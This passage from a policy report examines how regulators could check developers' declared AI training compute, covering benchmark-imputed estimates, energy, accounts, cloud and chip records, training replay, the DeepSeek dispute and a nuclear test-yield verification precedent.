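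The substitution also changes one of the study's main results. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute of the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's figure, it grew about 480-fold. At the study's slope, greater scale would then explain 2.1 of the 2.5 log-odds between the two models. The original calculation gives 2.9, which is more than the whole difference. Scale would still be the main cause, but better methods could also have contributed.

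### How earlier estimates have held up

The best way to test an outside estimate is to compare it with the true figure, if the developer later discloses it. This is rarely possible for closed models, because companies that withhold compute at release seldom publish it afterwards. The available evidence is partial disclosures and Epoch AI's revisions to its own estimates.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI considers a typical price, $20 million to $50 million would pay for 10 to 25 million hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours yield between 1.4×10²⁵ and 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's score-based estimate of 3.6×10²⁵ is at the top of this range, and its current figure of 2.7×10²⁵ is nearer the middle. The disclosure therefore supports the estimate to within a factor of two or three,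 although Amodei didn't say what the cost included.

Anthropic also corrected an outsider who had overestimated the training compute of one of its models. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* quotes a correction that the writer Ethan Mollick added to a post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI used that cost to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1×10²⁵ and 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, with a central figure of 3.4×10²⁵, about a third of 10²⁶.

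A statement by Inflection provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The company said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Inflection-2.5's weaker predecessor took 10²⁵ FLOP. If the newer model took at least as much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI estimates. But it is unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute. If it used a public estimate, the rough agreement between the two figures is only weak evidence of the true value.

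Epoch AI's revisions between mid-2025 and August 2026 show how stable its figures are, which is not the same as how accurate they are.

| Model | Basis in mid-2025 | Mid-2025 (FLOP) | August 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hardware and time | 2.1×10²⁵ | 2.1×10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cost | 3.4×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | Hardware and time | 4.6×10²⁶ | 3.5×10²⁶ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Benchmark scores | 3.6×10²⁵ | 2.7×10²⁵ |
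| GPT-4.5 | Benchmark scores | 6.4×10²⁵ | 3.8×10²⁶ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | Benchmark scores | 1.6×10²⁵ | None |

Estimates based on hardware or cost changed by at most a quarter. The largest revision was a sixfold correction to the score-based estimate for GPT-4.5. An error that large falls outside the 90% range of errors in Epoch AI's own test. GPT-4.5 was larger than any reference model in that test and, judging by the new figure, much less efficient.

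A revision to one model's estimate can also change the estimates for others. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training. An error in the Grok 3 figure would therefore carry over to Grok 4, the model at the top of the curve.

### Why score-imputed compute makes a reference curve circular

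If the reference curve is a straight line in log-odds and a silent developer's model has log-odds of y, the analyst assigns it this much compute:

log₁₀(imputed compute) = (y − a) / b

Putting this figure back into the curve gives the expected score:

a + b × (y − a) / b = y

When an analyst infers a model's compute by finding its score on the curve, the expected score equals the actual score, so the residual is zero whatever the developer did. Three developers might each have a model that scores 69%. One used 10²⁵ FLOP in the ordinary way, one used 10²⁶ inefficiently, and one used 10²⁴ and distilled a competitor's model. If none of them discloses its compute and the curve gives 69% at 10²⁵, the analyst records 10²⁵ for all three. The distilled model should have a compute factor of 10, but it looks as normal as the other two.

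In practice the residual is not exactly zero, because analysts take the median across several benchmarks and add other evidence. But if the estimate comes from scores alone, a residual on one benchmark mostly shows that the model did better or worse on that test than on the others, and it provides no independent information about compute.

Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores assumes typical efficiency, so it can hide how efficient the model really was. For GPT-4.5, this method gave 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP. If the true figure is 3.8×10²⁶, the model's compute factor on Epoch AI's curve is about 0.17, meaning it performed as if OpenAI had used a sixth of the compute. On the 809-model curve, the same figure gives a factor above 1. The curves disagree mainly because Epoch AI compared GPT-4.5 with a small group of efficient models, whereas the 809 models include many inefficient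 ones.

Imputation also passes on false declarations. If the developers in the reference set all understate their compute by the same factor, the estimate for a developer that disclosed nothing will be too low by that factor. The estimate would then look like independent confirmation of the declared figures, even though analysts had calculated it from them.

Epoch AI advises researchers to leave compute estimates based on benchmark scores out of studies of benchmarks and compute. Researchers can filter out these estimates using the "Training compute estimation method" field in Epoch AI's database.

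The filter requires a field that records how each compute figure was estimated, and it catches only figures imputed directly from benchmark scores. The August 2026 table lists benchmark-based capability scores next to compute figures but omits the method field, so anyone who fits a curve to it has to look up each model's method elsewhere. In the mid-2025 list, Epoch AI estimated compute for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly by scaling up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it had imputed from benchmarks. The filter would probably keep both models, even though their figures depend indirectly on benchmark scores.

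Mertens and colleagues, whose study is the kind this advice concerns, did not use compute figures that Epoch AI had imputed from scores. Thompson's token method does not infer compute from scores either, but his parameter counts are harder to classify. The *GPT-5* page includes a chart of model sizes estimated from prices. If developers charge more for better models, these estimates could partly reflect performance.

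Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an analysis of how fast training compute had grown in China and elsewhere. This is acceptable because the analysis relates compute to time, not to benchmark scores. The analysts kept the 11 estimates out of the main dataset because these were more speculative than the other figures, and found that adding them barely changed the result.

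### How imputed points distort the alarm

Even if imputed points leave the curve in the right place, they make it look more precise than it is. In a simple example, 40% of the models in the reference set have compute figures read exactly from the curve. The other 60% have true figures and scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of σ. The imputed models have no scatter, so the standard deviation for the whole set is:

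√(0.6 × σ² + 0.4 × 0) = 0.77σ

If residuals follow a bell curve, an inspector who sets an alarm at two standard deviations expects 2.3% of models with accurate declarations to trigger it. But two of the measured standard deviations equal only 1.55 of the true ones, so about 6.1% of these models would trigger the alarm.

Given the scatter in the 809-model study, an inspector should flag a developer at a compute factor of 18, but the imputed points lower that threshold to about 9.5. At the lower threshold, the inspector would catch about half of the developers that understated their compute tenfold, instead of a third, and would also flag more honest developers. That tradeoff may be reasonable, but the inspector would not know they were making it.

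The margin of error for the slope shrinks even more, because the imputed models reduce the scatter and increase the apparent number of observations. If the imputed models cover the same range of compute as the others, the margin is 40% narrower than the real data justify.

At the top of the curve, it is realistic for 40% of the compute figures to be imputed from benchmark scores. Of the 25 models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, nine (36%) had figures based wholly or partly on such scores. Counting the two Claude models whose figures were scaled up from an imputed one raises the share to 44%. These models are also the largest, so they influence the slope most. Excluding them leaves few points where a regulator needs the curve most, while keeping them makes the top of the curve largely an extension of its lower part.

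### Where imputation is useful

Score-imputed compute is still useful for questions that do not depend on the relationship between compute and capability. A regulator preparing to enforce a compute threshold, for example, needs to know roughly how many models will exceed it. Leaving out every model without a disclosed figure would undercount them, because the largest developers disclose the least.

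Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable models released in 2023 that were based on a new training run, but Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of them. The paper projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the European threshold. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so a systematic error in its estimates would affect both.

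To count the models above a compute threshold, analysts only need estimates that put each model on the right side of it. An error of 2.2-fold doesn't matter for a model at 10²⁶ FLOP when the threshold is 10²⁵, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. Errors do matter for models near the threshold. Besides its 33 models, the mid-2025 list mentions 22 that Epoch AI thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule out. Small counts are also sensitive to single errors. Only two models on the list had an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the later correction to GPT-4.5 would have made it three.

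A high imputed estimate for an undeclared model also gives a regulator good reason to ask its developer for records. The compute figure from those records should then replace the estimate in the reference curve.

### The missing figures for 2026

Epoch AI's August 2026 table lists capability scores but no training compute for closed models released that year by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It does list training compute for some open-weight models from 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, because analysts can count the parameters in the released files.

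Score-based estimation, the last resort, is no longer available for most of the missing models. The leading closed models of 2026 are reasoning models, which Epoch AI excludes from it, and their developers don't publish the inputs for the other methods. GPT-5, which scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a "Speculative" compute figure, but the closed models that have since overtaken it, up to GPT-5.5 Pro at 161, have none. A curve built from Epoch AI's estimates therefore stops well short of the current frontier.

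Epoch AI has begun estimating how much compute whole companies use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers five leading developers and their use of compute for research, training and running models. A company's total puts an upper limit on the compute it could have used to train one model, but it does not provide the model's actual training compute, which is needed to plot the model on the curve.

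## Checking one declared figure against independent records

A reference curve can show that a declared figure is unusual, but an inspector needs other evidence to decide whether it is false. A large training run leaves records in several places. The developer knows the model's design and data, a cloud company may bill for the chips, an electricity supplier meters the power, and auditors check the accounts. The table lists the main checks, roughly in order from most to least reliant on the developer's word.

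| Check | Access it needs | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two calculations | The developer's own figures | Whether the figures agree | Usable now |
| Energy use | Electricity readings for the site | Roughly how long the chips ran | Usable where readings exist |
| Company accounts | Audited filings | Upper limit on a company's yearly compute | Usable for listed companies |
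| Cloud records | Billing and activity data from the cloud company | Upper limit on one customer's compute | Data exist, but legal access is difficult |
| Chip and data-centre records | Sales records, public reports, satellite images | Upper limit for a company or country | Partly usable |
| Chip activity logs | Chips with built-in logging, regular inspections | Total work done by the logged chips | Not available yet |
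| Replay of training steps | Saved weights, training data and code | Compute that produced one particular model | No routine system yet |

### Comparing two calculations

Erben and colleagues propose that a regulator ask providers to calculate training compute twice, once from parameters and tokens and once from chips and time. The two results usually agree, and they differed by at most a factor of two even where analysts had to guess some of the inputs. A gap of more than tenfold would count as evidence that the provider had broken the reporting rules, and the regulator could demand the inputs behind both calculations.

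DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its developer published all the inputs. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Later stages of training took another 124,000 GPU-hours. With the model's 37 billion active parameters, the parameter formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, as before.

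For the hardware formula, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak speed at 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

2.664×10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP

The two calculations agree if utilisation was 35%, which is well within the usual range of 20% to 60%. A regulator who did not know the utilisation would get a hardware estimate between 1.9×10²⁴ and 5.7×10²⁴ FLOP. Both ends of that range are within a factor of two of the parameter estimate.

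The utilisation needed to make the two calculations agree is more informative than the size of the gap between them. If DeepSeek had declared ten times as many tokens for the same chip-hours, utilisation would have been 350%, which is impossible. With a third as many tokens, it would have been 12%, which is low enough to justify questions even though the gap would still be far below tenfold. A regulator could therefore ask for an explanation whenever utilisation falls outside the ordinary range, and reserve formal accusations for gaps above the tenfold limit.

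The regulator also has to know which peak speed to use. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes a version of the H800 with an 8-bit peak of 1.5×10¹⁵ FLOP/s and calculates a utilisation of 23%. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, describes a different version, the SXM. If the SXM's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, as is typical, utilisation for the same run was only 17%. A regulator who combined the SXM's 8-bit peak with a utilisation of 35% would estimate 6.6×10²⁴ FLOP, twice the figure from the parameter formula.

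*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also reports that, in a test on 2,048 chips, the model trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the declared amount. Each chip performed between 385 and 432 trillion operations per second, depending on how attention, the calculation that relates the tokens in a text to each other, is counted. Over the declared hours, that is between 3.7×10²⁴ and 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP. The parameter formula gives a lower figure partly because it leaves out attention.

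DeepSeek supplied nearly all of these figures, so their agreement shows that they are consistent but not that they are true. If the declared tokens and chip-hours were both a tenth of the real amounts, utilisation would still be 35%. The speed test makes the ratio of tokens to chip-hours more credible but does not verify the total number of tokens DeepSeek used.

The released files confirm the parameter count. Epoch AI calculated from the model's configuration file that 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters belong to experts, specialised parts of the model, only a few of which process each token. The file also shows how many experts are active at a time, so the figure of 37 billion active parameters does not rely on DeepSeek's own reporting, although the number of training tokens does.

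### The dispute over DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek's figures became controversial in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. One reason for doubt was that Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and performed much worse. A reference curve makes the same kind of comparison.

Epoch AI thought better methods explained the difference, since Llama 3 70B lacked many of DeepSeek-V3's design improvements. It found "no evidence they are underreporting costs" and considered the chip-hours rather high for a model of this design. The chip-hours were probably high because DeepSeek had spread the model's experts over many chips, so a great deal of token data had to travel between them. Epoch AI roughly estimated that one of several such exchanges could have taken more than 11 days if all the traffic had gone over the slower of the cluster's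 two networks.

The best-known criticism came from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the widely quoted $6 million training cost wrong because it left out research and the full cost of owning the hardware. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H800 and the more tightly restricted H100, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion.

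Most of this disagreement is about what the figure covers. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the critics do not dispute the chip-hours for the final run. Those chip-hours are compatible with the larger fleet. Patel and colleagues think the fleet included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which together could have supplied 2.664 million chip-hours in less than six days. An inspector who confirmed that DeepSeek owned these chips would know that it could have trained a much larger model, but not whether it did.

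American officials also questioned which chips DeepSeek had used, saying it had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the United States restricted their export, according to *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a September 2025 Reuters report on CTV News. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The dispute matters for export controls but has little effect on the compute estimate, because the H800 calculates as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. DeepSeek later acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older restricted chip, and said it had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model.

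DeepSeek declared a cost of $294,000 for R1 in a paper in *Nature*. This was on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek had assumed for DeepSeek-V3, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours. But DeepSeek also reported in the paper that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s, which is only about 41,000 chip-hours. If DeepSeek assumed the same price for R1, the $294,000 must include other stages.

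The declared cost can also be used to check an outside estimate, and the two are hard to reconcile. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 cost about $1 million and that the first phase of reasoning training alone took 6.1×10²³ FLOP. The declared 147,000 GPU-hours would yield only 5.2×10²³ FLOP even at full 16-bit speed, and Denain and Wu assume that this kind of training runs at no more than about 20% of that speed. The mismatch is weak evidence against DeepSeek, because Epoch AI took the number of questions and answers per training step from an earlier DeepSeek project and called this the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. When an outside estimate contradicts a declared figure, the inspector has to check the assumptions behind both.

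### Energy use

A regulator could estimate chip-hours from the electricity a cluster consumed. If each H800, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws about 1.3 kilowatts, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have used 3.5 gigawatt-hours.

An inspector would work in the other direction, from the electricity reading to the training compute. If each chip could truly draw anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6 kilowatts, 3.5 gigawatt-hours would correspond to between 2.2 and 3.5 million chip-hours. At 20% to 60% utilisation, training compute could be between 1.5×10²⁴ and 7.4×10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector would notice if the developer had declared a tenth of the true figure, but could easily miss a declaration that was half the true figure.

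The AI Act requires technical documentation to include a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption, so a European regulator can already ask for it. But a developer may have estimated the energy from its own chip-hours, in which case that estimate would automatically agree with the declared compute. A meter reading from the electricity supplier is better evidence, but it usually covers a whole site, including chips doing other work. It therefore gives only an upper limit on the energy used to train one model.

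### Company accounts

Developers that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did so when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings listed their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's released models. They added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

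| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. An inspector who knew only the total could not rule out that the company had spent all of it on final runs, so the accounts are consistent with final runs 4 to 10 times larger than stated. A single model's run could exceed its stated size by even more, because these shares cover everything a company released over about a year. Denain and Wu's central estimate for MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 is $18 million, about an eighth of the company's R&D compute spending.

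Denain and Wu calculated the cost of most final runs from Epoch AI's training-compute figures, which often rely on what developers publish about their models. They counted the remaining money as research, so the shares are not independent measurements of research spending. If MiniMax had understated a model's compute by half, they would have counted the cost of the hidden half as spending on experiments.

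Spending is also an imprecise measure of FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that a chip-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00 and that pre-training utilisation is between 15% and 35%. On those assumptions, MiniMax's $141 million could have paid for between 2.5×10²⁵ and 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. The whole range is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the accounts alone could not show that each of MiniMax's models was below it.

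Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations, and final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. An inspector estimating the largest run a company could have afforded should still assume the higher utilisation of a final run for all of the spending.

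The accounts also have to include all the computing. Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside computing companies but not the cost of the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu think most of Z.ai's research relied on outside companies, but an inspector would still have to add Z.ai's own chips before treating the total as an upper limit.

A spending limit is more useful for detecting overstatement, because a developer that exaggerates its compute may declare a run that would have cost more than its entire computing budget. If a company with MiniMax's budget declared 10²⁷ FLOP for one model, its accounts would show that it could not have afforded the run, even at the lowest price and highest utilisation in the range.

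A high share of spending on final runs might also be a sign of distillation, because a company that learns from a leading competitor's models needs fewer experiments and can put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, with the highest share of the three, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai also trails the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and an inspector should not base a suspicion on it.

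More accounts may follow, since Denain and Wu expected OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to go public.

### Cloud records

Cloud companies know which chips each customer rented and for how long, because they bill for them. They also monitor performance. A regulator could use these records to estimate a developer's compute without relying on the developer's report.

Erben and colleagues divide the task into identifying the type of work and measuring its size. One sign of a large training run is a customer's long use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network. DeepSeek-V3 would not have shown this sign because it trained on only 2,048 chips, so a regulator would also need to look at smaller clusters.

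The regulator could estimate the size of a customer's training run by applying the hardware formula to the rented chips and the rental time. Data on the traffic within and between chips would give a more precise estimate. Both estimates are upper limits, because the customer may have used some of the chips for experiments or for answering users' questions. The regulator would have to combine several kinds of measurement to attribute the compute to a particular model.

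Cloud records are most useful when a developer rents its computing from an outside company. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research computing, according to Denain and Wu, so its suppliers should have complete billing records. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so few outside bills would exist. Records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google.

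For European regulators, the law is a bigger obstacle than the technology. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or legal powers that apply abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for data proving that they complied. An honest developer whose model scores far above the reference curve would have good reason to do this.

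Cloud companies could also identify large customers to the authorities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would help a regulator find developers that don't declare their training compute. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to identify foreign customers that trained highly capable models and to report the training to the government.

### Chips and data centres

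A developer can't use more compute than its chips can provide. If a regulator knows how many chips a developer owns or rents, it can use the hardware formula to calculate the largest training run the developer could have done in a given time. Most leading runs last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues consider runs of more than a year unlikely.

For DeepSeek, this limit is 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times the declared amount. It assumes that the company used all 20,000 H800s and H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate for 54 days at 35% utilisation. Like the spending limit, this limit is loose because companies own many more chips than they use for any one training run.

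Regulators could build a map of large clusters from company announcements, chip makers' sales records and mandatory reports. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Satellite images and energy data could help find undeclared clusters. Erben and colleagues regard such monitoring as a last resort because it is intrusive.

The regulator also has to choose which clusters to include. The revoked American order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek-V3's cluster had about 2% of that speed, but at 35% utilisation it could still cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five and a half months. A map limited to clusters above the American threshold would therefore miss some that can train regulated models.

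Epoch AI's data on chip users can provide upper limits on compute for five leading developers. For a whole country, analysts would start from the number of chips sold there and add any that arrived despite export controls. The number of these additional chips is hard to estimate, as reports about DeepSeek's newer models illustrate.

On 23 February 2026, a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, which the United States bars from export to China. The official would not say how the government knew, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the "expansive use of export controls". Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip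 despite US ban* adds that a foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

Technical evidence followed in November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training, software fills a model with random starting values, and traces of these remain in the finished weights. Will DePue searched for the hardware and settings that reproduce these starting values. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six.

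This check needs no cooperation from the developer if the weights are public. It shows which type of chip created the starting values, but DePue cautions that this supports, rather than proves, the conclusion that the same chips did the training. The check doesn't measure the amount of compute, but the type of chip affects the hardware formula. If a developer declares chip-hours on an older chip but used a faster one, the formula will understate its training compute.

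Employees may know which of a company's chips trained which model, and for how long. European law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities consider whether this protection is enough. An inspector could learn from an employee's report which records to request, but the regulator can't count on receiving one.

### Chip activity logs

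Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which chips log their own activity, regulators regularly inspect the logs, and authorities track chips from the factory onwards. The logs would show how much work the inspected chips had done, and the tracking would show whether inspectors had seen all the chips. Together they could reveal understated compute and undeclared training runs.

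The technology for such a system is not available yet. Introducing it everywhere would require governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers to work together. Regulators would also need physical or remote access to the chips, directly or through a third party that both sides trust.

Developers already keep utilisation logs, but these have limits as evidence. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which makes the logs of individual chips unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the whole cluster instead, though these give an inspector less detail to check. Current tools also can't measure utilisation separately for programs that share a chip. If a developer trains one model on a chip while using the same chip to answer questions with another, the log shows only their combined activity.

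An inspector must also make sure that the log and the declared figure count the same operations. A perfect log would include the operations that chips repeat to save memory, but an honest developer may leave these out of its report. The inspector would have to subtract the repeated operations from the log, or ask every developer to include them.

A log that only counts operations sets an upper bound on the chips' total compute but does not connect that compute to a model. If the chips also saved a digital fingerprint of the weights in their memory from time to time, an inspector could match these fingerprints to the versions of the model that the developer stored during training.

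### Replaying training steps

An inspector can verify part of a training run by repeating it. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the software adjusts the weights slightly. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data, the code and the settings. The inspector picks some intervals at random. For each one, the inspector starts from the saved weights, trains on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. Small differences are normal because chips can round numbers differently.

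*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that a training step took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 chips and processed about 63 million tokens. At that size, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 235,000 steps, each using 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP by the parameter formula. An inspector with a cluster of the same size could replay 300 steps, about 0.1% of the original run, in an hour and 40 minutes, plus the time to load the data and weights.

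A random sample of this size can give strong assurance. If a share f of the recorded steps is false and the inspector replays n of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 replays have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 10% are false, 29 replays give the same chance and take about ten minutes.

Replay ties compute to one model, because the recorded steps must lead to the released weights. The inspector calculates the operations in each verified step and adds them up. The record must begin with the random starting values and include the later stages of training, or the total will be incomplete. Replay does not measure failed experiments or other work on the same chips, so an inspector who also needs the company's total compute would need chip logs as well.

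Replay requires more sensitive access than any of the other checks. The inspector needs the weights, training data and code, which developers guard closely, and chips to run them on. The inspector could work in a secure facility and release only the result of the comparison.

An inspector with access to the training data could also look for text generated by another model. Finding such text would help explain why a model scores far above the reference curve even though its declared compute is correct.

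## A precedent: calibrating seismic estimates of nuclear test yields

An inspector who replayed a training run would have a compute figure that does not depend on the developer's word, and could use it to correct the reference curve. Seismologists have corrected a curve in a similar way. In the 1980s, the United States used that curve to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic measurements, and American officials and scientists disagreed over whether the results showed that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty.

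The agreement was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Each country monitored the other with its own equipment, so American seismologists had to estimate Soviet yields from ground vibrations, generally recorded more than 2,000 kilometres away.

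### The magnitude–yield curve

Seismologists express the strength of these vibrations as a magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means waves ten times as large. For nuclear tests, they mostly used P waves, the compression waves that travel down through the Earth and arrive first. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how they related magnitude to yield:

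magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

This is the same equation as the compute curve, with magnitude in place of capability and yield in place of training compute. To estimate the yield of a foreign test, seismologists measured the magnitude and solved for yield:

yield = 10^((magnitude − a) / b)

American seismologists needed explosions of known yield to find a and b. According to Evernden and Marsh (1987), the United States had declassified enough of its own yields to fit the curve accurately for its test site in Nevada. The Soviet Union had announced only a few. The Americans therefore had figures they could trust, but for Nevada rather than the Soviet test sites. An inspector of AI developers often has a different problem, which is that the figures come from the right companies but the inspector can't trust them.

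Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath the test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten. This rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well, so an explosion there produces a higher magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a curve for each site, both taken from earlier studies of contained nuclear explosions:

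Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk. If an analyst used the Nevada curve for the Soviet test, the calculation would be:

(6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669, and 10^2.669 ≈ 467 kilotons

A Soviet test at the limit would appear to be about three times the limit, and a 44-kiloton test would appear to be at the limit. The error also varies with yield because the two curves have different slopes. The Nevada curve overestimates a 150-kiloton Soviet test by a factor of 3.1 and a 10-kiloton one by a factor of 3.8.

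### The dispute over the correction

American analysts knew about this bias and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before calculating yields. They disagreed about how large it should be. The table applies several corrections to a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk, using the two published curves. (The government kept the constants of its own curve secret.)

| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
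|---|---|
| None | 467 |
| 0.2 | 264 |
| 0.3 | 199 |
| 0.4 | 150 |

A difference of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a small disagreement about geology could change whether a test looked legal.

Seismologists could estimate the correction without knowing any Soviet yields by comparing each explosion's P waves with its surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada. At the same surface-wave magnitude, Soviet tests had P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 units higher than Nevada tests. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also indicated hot rock beneath the western United States. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to use a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

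In March 1987 the Reagan administration still told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found the seismic evidence consistent with compliance. Under some corrections, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests under the same method. If every test were conducted exactly at the limit, random error alone would put about half of the estimates above it. With a correction of 0.35, and surface waves included where available, the estimated yields of the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons.

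Seismologists could reduce random error by combining several types of wave. At the Nevada site, estimates from P waves alone were accurate to within a factor of 1.45 in 95 of 100 cases, and combining three measures reduced this to 1.33. But averaging can't remove a bias that affects every test at a site. A country that wants to cheat can't predict how random error will affect its next test, but it can exploit a bias that it knows about and the other side has missed.

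### Declared yields as a remedy

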